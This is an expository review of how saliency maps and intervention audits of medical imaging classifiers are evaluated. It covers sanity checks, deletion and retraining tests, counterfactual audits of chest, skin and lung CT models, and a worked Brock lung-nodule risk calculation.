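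Zhang and colleagues evaluated seven heatmap methods on 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MRI images, using hard-to-see alterations. Two radiologists who tried to spot the altered radiographs among 270 pairs were right less than 44.8% of the time. On the chest radiographs, no method had a correlation above 0.25 for sensitivity (whether the map changes when the prediction does) or above 0.12 for robustness (whether the map stays the same when the prediction does). The team also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without knowing its internal details, and reduced its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps.

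A radiologist relying on the prototype's heatmaps would have had no warning that its accuracy had dropped. Still, an unchanged heatmap is not always wrong. Software commonly rescales each map so that its hottest point gets the brightest colour. If the network then detects weaker evidence in the same place, the score falls but the map looks identical, because it shows the location of the evidence and not its strength. Zhang and colleagues were also looking for vulnerabilities, so their correlations show how badly heatmaps can perform more than how often they perform that badly on ordinary films.

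### Scrambling the network's weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation of that learning should change if the weights are erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test based on this idea. The tester makes a heatmap from the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and makes the heatmap again. The tester then randomises the layers below one at a time, making a new heatmap after each, until nothing the network learned is left. Software compares each new heatmap with the original, for example by ranking the pixels in both by importance and correlating the ranks. If the correlation stays near 1, the method would produce much the same heatmap for an untrained network.

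Plain gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while passing back through the layers, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the heatmaps did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers had scrambled.

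Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture and needs neither a model nor training data. On a chest film, such a filter would probably pick out the ribs and the border of the heart, but also the edge of a collapsed lung, which a radiologist would hope to see highlighted.

Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image goes from blank to full intensity, was harder to judge. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network, the method's heatmap of a bird still looked like a bird. The signs of the attributions were now unrelated to the original ones, so pixels that had counted for the prediction might now count against it. But a viewer who saw only the sizes of the attributions would have found the heatmap convincing.

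In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, which they compare to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. They then trained a new network on the shuffled labels. It matched those labels on more than 95% of its training images, which it could do only by memorizing them, and did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it does not explain the relationship between the scans and the diagnoses.

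Weight randomisation can overturn a ranking based on localisation. In the brain MRI study, LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score of the existing methods, at 30.7%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues then randomised only the part of the network that turns its internal features into a diagnosis, so it could no longer classify anything. LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, while Grad-CAM's fell to 0.33. (LayerCAM was designed to draw on earlier layers than the one they used, so it may do better elsewhere.) Eigen CAM ignores the network's score, so its correlation was inevitably 1.00. Similarly, XRAI was the best at finding disease of the eight methods Arun and colleagues tested, but its heatmaps stayed too similar to the originals even after they randomised the whole network.

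Failing the test can rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor. A method that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, since new weights would produce new speckle. The result also depends on how the tester designs the test. Guided backpropagation failed in the original experiments but passed on both of Arun's chest datasets. Arun and colleagues used their own criterion, under which a method passed if its maps from the trained and scrambled networks were less alike than its maps of two random patients.

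*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of sanity checks also depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, almost any map will cover it, whether or not the network has learned anything. In new tasks where the picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the checks too.

### Deletion and insertion

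Even a heatmap that depends on the network may mark the wrong pixels. The deletion test, as Petsiuk and colleagues define it, checks for this by removing pixels in stages, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, until the image is blank. After each removal, software records the network's confidence in its original prediction. If the heatmap has ranked the pixels well, confidence should drop sharply early on.

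The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the image removed, so lower is better. With $n$ equal steps and confidences $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n$, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{c_k+c_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose two heatmaps explain the same pneumothorax score of 0.90, and the software removes a quarter of the film at a time, starting with the pixels each heatmap ranks highest. With the first heatmap, the model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The averages over the four steps are 0.70, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, and their mean, 0.375, is the area under the curve. With the second heatmap, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, and the area is 0.6125. Both curves start and end at the same confidence, but the first has the smaller area because the important pixels were removed sooner, so the first heatmap ranks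 the evidence better.

In the insertion test, the software instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in order of importance. With a good heatmap, the model's confidence rises early, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better.

The deletion and insertion tests can disagree about the same heatmap. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours maps that pick out a few important regions sharply, whereas insertion favours more spread-out maps, because they restore useful secondary information along with the main evidence. The new method in the brain MRI study had the best insertion score of the methods compared, at 0.847, but its deletion score of 0.510 was worse than Grad-CAM's 0.465. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that this deletion score is unreliable because removing the scattered pixels their map highlights leaves a brain with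 missing tissue, which is too unlike the training images. They may well be right, but they have an interest in doubting a test on which their method did badly.

Their complaint applies to every test that removes pixels, because something has to replace them. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that the replacement can itself become false evidence. If the software restores an oval region on a plain background, for example, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred background for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black patch near the edge of the lung could resemble the pneumothorax it was meant to remove.

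### Retraining after removal

Damaging an image can lower a model's confidence by removing evidence or by making the image unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured these effects on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The original network classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new network, trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network couldn't use it because it had never seen such images.

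This led them to propose remove and retrain, or ROAR. They make a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with different fractions of pixels removed, training five networks for each fraction to reduce the effect of chance. If the heatmaps found the pixels that matter, even a network trained on the altered images should perform badly.

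When Hooker and colleagues retrained the model after deleting pixels, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all failed to beat a random ranking of pixels, though they had seemed to work in the ordinary deletion test, which involves no retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy versions of a heatmap, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew that only four of sixteen features carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when features were removed in the worst possible order, whereas with retraining it held until the informative features started being removed.

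Retraining fixes the problem of unfamiliar images but creates others that matter when auditing a medical product. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is no longer the one they set out to explain. If a chest network relies on drains, a replacement trained on images without them may learn to use the lung edge and do just as well. The test would then make the drains seem unimportant, even though the network in the hospital depends on them. The test also requires the vendor's training data, which a hospital is unlikely to have.

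*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels also give the retrained network a new cue. If the heatmaps mark drains precisely, the damaged films will have drain-shaped holes. The retrained network can learn to detect those holes, so a perfect heatmap might get a poor score.

Developers could also improve their scores without improving their explanations. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heatmaps without using the network or the data, so the processing could not have added information about how the network decides. The scores often went up anyway. The researchers trace this to a bias towards blurry maps, which they also found in ROAD, a variant of the test.

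### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed how much the choice of filling matters in a medical case. Their network classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained it on 792 samples, each a scan of one breast, and held back 116 for testing. The network is a transformer that divides each slice into patches and calculates attention weights, which set how much each patch influences the processing of the others.

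They evaluated seven heatmap methods. Two of them, last-layer attention and attention rollout, display the attention values themselves and give the same map whichever diagnosis you ask about. The other five use gradients and can explain a particular diagnosis. These are Grad-CAM, its relative HiResCAM, and three methods that combine gradients with attention (Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout).

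The researchers ran the deletion test on these five methods and on a random order of patches, using four ways of removing a patch. They made it black, white, or the darkest value in that scan, or they used attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the network from using the patch. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. It omits GMAR, whose scores on this test were close to Grad-SAM's.

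| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The same network, scans and heatmaps gave different results with black patches and with attention masking. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and random order scored 0.355, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. That result alone could suggest that the heatmaps contain hardly any information about the network. With attention masking, the best score was 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

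The likely reason is that black patches take the scan far outside the training data. The researchers had rescaled the scans so that pixel values had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and they set black patches to −10, which is darker than anything in the test scans. The network was not trained on squares that dark, so after a few of them its output may depend more on the squares than on the tissue they cover. The order in which patches are covered would then hardly affect the score. All the scores in the black column are close to one third, which is roughly what a network choosing between three diagnoses would average if it could no longer tell the scans apart.

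Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four because it removes a patch from the calculation without replacing it. They also favour it for its wider spread of scores, but this is a weaker argument, since a test can spread scores widely and still rank the methods in the wrong order. Attention masking works only on transformers. An auditor of the 121-layer chest network, which has no attention to mask, would have to choose something to replace the patch with, as would a hospital that can send images to a vendor's software but cannot access its internals.

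Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two methods under all four ways of removing patches, although their order varied. With attention masking, they tied on deletion, Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), and rollout was ahead when only the first 30% of patches removed were counted (0.110 to 0.117, where lower is better). An auditor might reasonably prefer rollout for examining the hottest part of the map and Grad-CAM for examining the whole ranking of patches.

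The researchers also checked whether the comparison with the two attention-only methods was fair. When they averaged each gradient-based map over the three diagnoses, so that it no longer explained any one of them, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind last-layer attention at 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from its maps being specific to one diagnosis.

The network's poor performance is an obvious reason to worry about these results. It was right on 57% of the test samples and caught only 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should reflect how a model decides, however well it performs. This is correct, and bad models are the ones auditors most need to understand. But the researchers also say it is unclear whether their ranking of methods would carry over to stronger models. The finding about black patches doesn't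 depend on that ranking, and it fits what Hooker and colleagues saw in a much more accurate network.

### What if a rule asked for one fidelity score?

Suppose a regulator required heatmaps to have a deletion score below 0.36. On the breast scans, a developer who used black patches could pass with any of the methods in the table, or even by removing patches at random. With attention masking, only Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout would pass. Requiring a heatmap to beat random order would be better, but the result would still depend on how the developer removed patches, since HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black patches and much better than random with attention masking.

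A usable rule would therefore have to specify how the evaluator removes the patches, and require the score for removing them in random order from the same images. Requiring weight randomisation would also be sensible. That test takes little effort for anyone who has the network, involves no damaged images, and would have flagged LayerCAM and XRAI.

The regulator also could not approve a method just because it had done well elsewhere. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on three networks, using everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images. They ranked the methods on six scores, covering fidelity, localisation and stability under small changes to the input. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, came first on one network and close to last on another. Grad-CAM came first on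 that second network but fourth on the first, where it did particularly badly on CT images. The rankings also varied by score, so a method could do well on fidelity and still be unstable.

Even this benchmark leaves out cases that matter to an auditor. Kowsar and colleagues dropped both chest X-ray datasets from the collection they used because the results on them were unreliable, and they computed the scores only on images the network had classified correctly. They leave to further work the question of how faithful the heatmaps are when the network is wrong.

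## Can an audit establish which evidence a model relies on?

The deletion test is an experiment on the network that alters an image and records how the network's score changes. An intervention audit is a similar experiment in which the alteration is something a doctor could name, such as erasing a chest drain or adding a nodule to a lung.

A trained network's weights are fixed, so the same X-ray always gets the same score. If an auditor erases the drain from an X-ray and the pneumothorax score falls, the edit caused the fall, because nothing else changed. Comparing patients with and without drains would give much weaker evidence. Patients with drains tend to be sicker, and more of them are X-rayed lying down, so either difference could explain their higher scores.

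A heatmap does not support the same conclusion, even if it is faithful. Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM calculate how the score would respond to very slight changes. A score that barely changes when a drain is made slightly fainter may still drop sharply when the drain is removed. The heatmap also highlights a region of the image without identifying an object in it.

For the causal claim to hold, the edit must change only what the auditor says it changes, and the edited film must still resemble the films the network was trained on.

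### Letters and shoulders on COVID-19 films

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label.

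The networks lost half their predictive performance on films from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Heatmaps often marked the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the printed letters that show the patient's left or right side.

The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The swap raised the negative film's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 (multiplying the odds by about a million) and lowered the positive film's by 5.63 (dividing them by about 280). They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's log odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive film's by as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film, where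 they tended to appear in the positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57.

These figures come from individual films, so they show that the markers and shoulders can have a very large effect on the score, but not how large the effect usually is. The random patches show that the score did not change merely because a rectangle was pasted in.

DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists at both. They found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, in images from either source. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. That is plausible, but they showed only that networks could learn these two features, and did not measure how much the COVID-19 models used them.

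Tests of the data alone can identify shortcuts that a model could exploit, but not whether it does. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check whether one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive films in a collection from the negative ones. The networks found both differences in COVIDx, an early public collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. To learn whether a model trained on COVIDx exploits these differences, an auditor would have to alter the sharpness or contrast of a film and run the model again.

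### Five skin cancer classifiers

The marker swap worked because the researchers already suspected that the model relied on the markers. For skin images, DeGrave and a different team used a method that does not require suspecting a particular feature in advance. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues), a preprint published in Nature Biomedical Engineering as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two consumer smartphone apps.

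For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators that turn a photograph into two counterfactuals, one that the classifier scores as benign and one as malignant. The training rewarded images that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and got the intended score. They modified an earlier version of the technique so that the generator would change a feature only if doing so moved the score in the intended direction. Without this change, the two images could differ in ways that had nothing to do with the classifier.

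Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which image was which. They first chose the image in each pair that looked more like a melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they noticed. The pairs covered thousands of images, enough to combine explanations of single cases into a description of each classifier.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. It usually raised the malignancy score, as it would raise a dermatologist's suspicion. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and texture. A pinker tint lowered the malignancy score from one classifier, DeepDerm, and raised the score from another, Scanoma. A heatmap would probably not reveal this effect, because the tint covers the whole image.

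The researchers checked the finding about colour with a simpler intervention, shifting the tint of 20,260 images with a formula instead of a generator. The classifiers' scores moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested. The researchers could not do this for most other features, since no reliable tool could, for example, add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

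DeGrave and colleagues caution that how often a feature differed between the images only roughly indicates how strongly it affects the score. The generators could also blend features with different causes. When the malignant version had darker background skin, the researchers could not tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be worrying, but each would need a different remedy.

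### Removing and inserting lung nodules

In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) chose in advance what to vary. Sybil is a network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. Researchers have validated it in several countries. The audit focused on pulmonary nodules, small growths in the lung that are the main sign radiologists use to judge this risk.

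To remove a nodule, the software blanks out that part of the scan, and a generator fills the gap with likely lung tissue. This tissue is likely to be healthy because nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung. To insert a nodule, the software pastes one in from another patient, adds noise to the area and has the generator remove the noise, which blends the nodule into its surroundings. The software must add enough noise to hide the seam, but not so much that the nodule changes.

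To check the results, two radiologists looked at 40 small cubes of lung, half real healthy tissue and half with a nodule removed. They identified which were real with 57% accuracy, statistically no better than guessing. They also compared 110 inserted nodules with the originals at 11 noise levels, and the researchers used the level that best preserved the nodule without visible flaws. The results are encouraging, but the sample was small. Even if both radiologists judged all 40 cubes, 80 judgements could not rule out a true accuracy of two in three.

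Sobieski and colleagues then proposed that Sybil's score for a given scan is close to a simple sum:

$$s \approx b + \sum_{i} a_i n_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, n_i n_j$$

Here $s$ is the log odds of cancer that Sybil gives the scan, and $b$ is the baseline, the score after the software has removed every nodule. Each $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $a_i$ is what that nodule contributes, and $c_{ij}$ is a correction for nodules $i$ and $j$ appearing together. To find the coefficients, the researchers ran Sybil on a version of the scan for every possible combination of its nodules.

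They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 if the equation reproduces every score and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average score. With only the baseline and single-nodule terms, $R^2$ was close to 1 for most scans. Adding the pairwise terms removed nearly all the exceptions, and they concluded that the results strongly support their hypothesis.

### Is Sybil's score really a sum over nodules?

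An equation with as many coefficients as there are scores to explain will fit them perfectly, whatever the network does. A scan with one nodule has two versions, with the nodule and without it, and the additive equation has two coefficients, so $R^2$ must be 1. A scan with two nodules has four versions, and the pairwise equation has four coefficients, so it also fits perfectly.

| Nodules in scan | Versions of the scan | Coefficients without pairs | Coefficients with pairs |
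|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 |

The fit therefore tests the additive equation only on scans with at least two nodules, and the pairwise equation only on scans with at least three. One of the two datasets, LUNA25, has 6,163 annotated nodules in 4,069 scans, or about 1.5 per scan. If every scan has at least one nodule, at least 48% have exactly one and at least 74% have one or two. The researchers calculated $R^2$ only on LUNA25's test split, but unless that split is unusual, a large share of the perfect fits were mathematically guaranteed.

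An additive equation can also have a high $R^2$ despite a substantial interaction. Suppose a scan's log odds are −3 with no nodules, −2 with only the first, −1.5 with only the second, and −1 with both. The first nodule adds 1 when it is alone but only 0.5 when the second is present. The Shapley value averages each nodule's effect over the two orders in which they can be added, which gives 0.75 for the first and 1.25 for the second. The additive equation with these values still has an $R^2$ of 0.94.

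Sobieski and colleagues fit new coefficients to every scan, so their fits do not justify their further inference that Sybil processes nodules independently of the rest of the scan. The same nodule could add 2 to one patient's score and nothing to another's, even if both fits were perfect. Their insertion experiments show that a nodule's effect depends on its location.

A fairer test would report the fit only for scans with three or more nodules. It would also help to predict a nodule's effect in one scan from its effect in another. Sybil may well be close to additive, but these results are much weaker evidence of this than they appear. The audit's most important findings do not depend on the equation, since each comes from comparing Sybil's scores before and after an edit.

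### Electrodes and the edge of the lung

The simplest comparison is between a scan and the same scan with every nodule removed. For a sizeable group of the confirmed cancers in LUNA25, removing the nodules hardly changed the predicted risk. Sobieski and colleagues take this to mean that Sybil often relies on the background rather than on known tumours. But for this dataset they had only the centre of each nodule and drew a sphere around it, so some removals may have left part of the tumour behind. In their other dataset, where radiologists had outlined the nodules, the nodules contributed more to the predicted risk, though the patients also had more severe disease.

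The researchers then used the same generator to replace other parts of the scan. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. In another scan, Sybil responded to what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. Sybil may have learned to associate electrodes with seriously ill patients, but that is a guess about its training. The electrode result is from one patient, and the radiologists checked the realism of lung tissue only. Still, electrodes are not a sign of cancer, and a hospital would want to know that they can double a patient's predicted risk.

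The auditors found the electrodes by following Sybil's attention maps, which show the regions it weights most heavily. The edit then showed that the region affected Sybil's output. The removal and insertion tests need only Sybil's inputs and outputs, but this search needed access to its internals, which a hospital may not have for a commercial product.

The researchers inserted 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans, for roughly 200,000 insertions. The same nodule raised the score more in the upper lobes than lower down, which agrees with established clinical risk models. But malignant nodules had less effect near the pleura, the membrane around the lung, while the effect of benign nodules did not weaken there. This is dangerous because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually starts in the outer part of the lung. The researchers suspect this happens because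 such networks pad the borders of an image with zeros.

There were many insertions, but they involved only 12 scans, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Distance from the pleura alone explained 7% of the variation in the effect, and 46% when the analysis included a separate trend for each nodule. A nodule pasted against the chest wall may also look less natural than one surrounded by lung. However, Sybil also gave little weight to real malignant nodules near the pleura in patients whose cancer it missed, in one case on successive yearly scans. An artefact of the pasting is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

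### Did the edit change anything else?

Even when radiologists cannot spot an edit, the network may respond to it, because the generator might leave a faint texture that raises or lowers the score. Sobieski and colleagues tested for this by replacing random regions of lung that contained no nodule and that Sybil had not singled out. The score barely changed, which is better evidence than the radiologists' check because it measures the network's response directly. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that the generator performs less well with unusually large nodules.

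An edit can also change features other than the one it targets. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built a generator with seven controls, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for moles. They measured the generated images with a separate network. Turning up the pigmentation control raised that network's measure of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its measure of blue-whitish veil, a hazy patch over the mole, by 7.2. If a melanoma score rises after such an edit, the auditor cannot immediately attribute the rise to pigmentation.

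Rahman and colleagues tested their audit by training classifiers to detect one checklist feature each, then checking whether the audit identified that feature. It failed for the classifier trained to detect the veil because of how they had chosen the training images. Veils are rare, and the images with high and low veil scores differed more in their blood vessels than in their veils. The classifier had therefore learned other features, which the audit reported.

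They then paired images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six, and trained new classifiers on these pairs. The audit identified the right feature in all 16, compared with 11 for their version of the concept method TCAV. This is a good result, although they designed the second test after the first had failed, and it covered only four of the seven features.

The study also included 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. Even so, 13% of the tests on these classifiers showed a statistically significant positive effect. An auditor who reports that a feature has a significant effect should therefore say how much larger that effect is than in a classifier that learned nothing. The pigmentation control met this standard. It raised the score of all 15 real melanoma classifiers trained on one dataset, and its average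 effect was about four times as large as in the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) runs a similar test with artefacts. It adds a fake microscope border to some of the melanoma images used for training, so that the model learns the border as a shortcut. It then adds a timestamp to many of the auditing images that have the border. The more often the two appear together, the easier it is for an audit to wrongly attribute the border's effect to the timestamp.

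### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor must suspect that a model relies on drains before testing this by erasing one. Explanation methods would be most valuable if they revealed shortcuts that the auditor had not thought of, and researchers can test whether they do by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand and knee radiographs and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class only.

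To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to clean images. They called the network spurious if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the tagged class, and normal if no planted feature switched as many as 10%. They could then compare explanations of networks whose behaviour they knew.

On hand films with a tag, the heatmaps for the spurious network scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps for the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a bright tag on a heatmap is poor evidence that the network uses it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

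To imitate an auditor who has never seen the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' heatmaps on clean films. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone, but the maps did differ: for three of the four methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which the researchers describe as weak. In practice, though, an auditor has only the network under audit, with no normal version to compare it with, and would not know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

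Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the spurious classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a 3. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

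The explanations made people more hesitant, but without a warning they did not lead anyone to a clear rejection. The participants were judging dog breeds, and a radiologist might be quicker to notice something odd on a radiograph. A radiologist would also have to look at films that contain the tag, because a heatmap cannot mark a tag that is not there.

Later methods search many explanations at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps of a large set of images so that unusual strategies may stand out as separate clusters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sums heatmap values within named parts of each image, and reports detecting shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of everyday photographs.

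Results on medical images are mixed. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested explanations on a set of chest films, some with artificially altered brightness. One way of grouping the explanations put the altered films in a clear cluster, but another did not. The paper also describes adding a timestamp to images of the digestive tract. None of the typical patterns that its method extracted from the network focused mainly on the timestamp, and an auditor reading those patterns would have seen mostly clinically relevant features.

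Even when a search succeeds, someone has to recognize what it has found. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a tool for editing chest X-rays, notes that experts have to go through large sets of heatmaps by hand to spot shortcuts. Some cues are invisible to them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. The dermatology audit is probably the best model for an open-ended search, because its generators searched for whatever moved the score and the dermatologists had no fixed list to choose from. The dermatologists could still report only what they could see and describe.

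### Explanations that can be proved wrong

Once an auditor has a suspicion, they need to state it precisely enough to test. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is a measurement and that an explanation should be a hypothesis, stated in words, that predicts the model's output. They say that people must be able to criticize a good explanation, that its details must be hard to change without spoiling its predictions, and that its credibility must not depend on who proposed it.

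They tried this on a published model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using small patches of tissue slides. They put together an explanation from its developers' analyses: aggressive tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organized tissue and immune cells lower it. They then slid a window across a slide so that one of these features gradually came into view, and watched how the score changed.

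Tumour cells mixed with fat raised the score, as predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, often elsewhere too, which contradicts the explanation. Immune cells raised the score in one place and lowered it in others. These experiments are less controlled than removing a nodule, because moving the window removes tissue on one side while adding it on the other, but they use real tissue and need no generator.

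To compare rival explanations, Schirris and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o describe each of 132 patches and then use an explanation to guess whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing. The detailed explanation and a crude one that mentioned only tumour cells and immune cells both reached 0.62. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the crude one 0.77. The test could rule out an irrelevant explanation but could not show that the extra detail was correct, and some of the errors may have been GPT-4o's.

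Predicting scores on ordinary images also can't show which of two features a model relies on when they occur together, a weakness that intervention audits are meant to overcome. An explanation of the chest network based on the lung edge and one based on the drain would predict its scores equally well if every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain. If the auditor erased the drain from a film, the lung-edge explanation would predict that the pneumothorax score stays high, and the drain explanation would predict that it falls.

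## What does a transparent model with a weight for each factor add to an audit?

A transparent model lets auditors inspect the whole calculation, whereas editing a medical image shows them only how a network responds to that one change. Auditors can use a transparent model as a benchmark for the opaque model's accuracy, a test case for explanation methods, a surrogate that imitates the opaque model, or a replacement for it. Each use needs its own evidence, because a good benchmark for accuracy, for example, may reveal nothing about how the opaque model works.

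### A lung cancer score worked by hand

The Brock, or PanCan, model estimates the chance that a nodule on a CT scan is lung cancer. Its developers used logistic regression to fit it to data from a Canadian screening study. British and American guidelines already include the model, according to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which gives the reasoning behind Australia's lung screening rules.

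The model calculates the log odds of cancer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of cancer. It does this by adding a constant and a term for each of nine factors. The table below applies the coefficients from Medical Algorithms, a website of clinical formulas, to a patient described in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025). She was 50 and had emphysema and a single 19 mm nodule, which was benign. The table assumes that the nodule was solid.

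| Factor | Rule | Patient | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −6.7892 |
| Age | 0.0287 × (age − 62) | 50 | −0.3444 |
| Sex | 0.6011 if female | female | 0.6011 |
| Family history of lung cancer | 0.2961 if yes | no | 0 |
| Emphysema | 0.2953 if yes | yes | 0.2953 |
| Nodule size | −5.3854 × [(mm/10)^−0.5 − 1.5811] | 19 mm | 4.6081 |
| Nodule type | 0.3770 if part-solid, −0.1276 if nonsolid | solid | 0 |
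| Upper lobe of the lung | 0.6581 if yes | yes | 0.6581 |
| Number of nodules | −0.0824 × (number − 4) | 1 | 0.2472 |
| Spiculation (a spiky edge) | 0.7729 if yes | no | 0 |
| **Total log odds** | | | **−0.7238** |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.7238), or 32.7%, which matches the published score for this patient. (Medical Algorithms also tells users to subtract 4 mm from the size first, but the formula reproduces the published score only without that step.)

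Without emphysema, the patient's log odds would be −1.0191 and the probability 26.5%, so emphysema adds about six percentage points. For another patient in the press release, a 71-year-old man with a 6.8 mm nodule, the same weight of 0.2953 would raise the probability only from 1.2% to 1.7%. The weight is constant in log odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on the patient's other factors, so a clinician who assumes emphysema always adds six points will be wrong about most patients.

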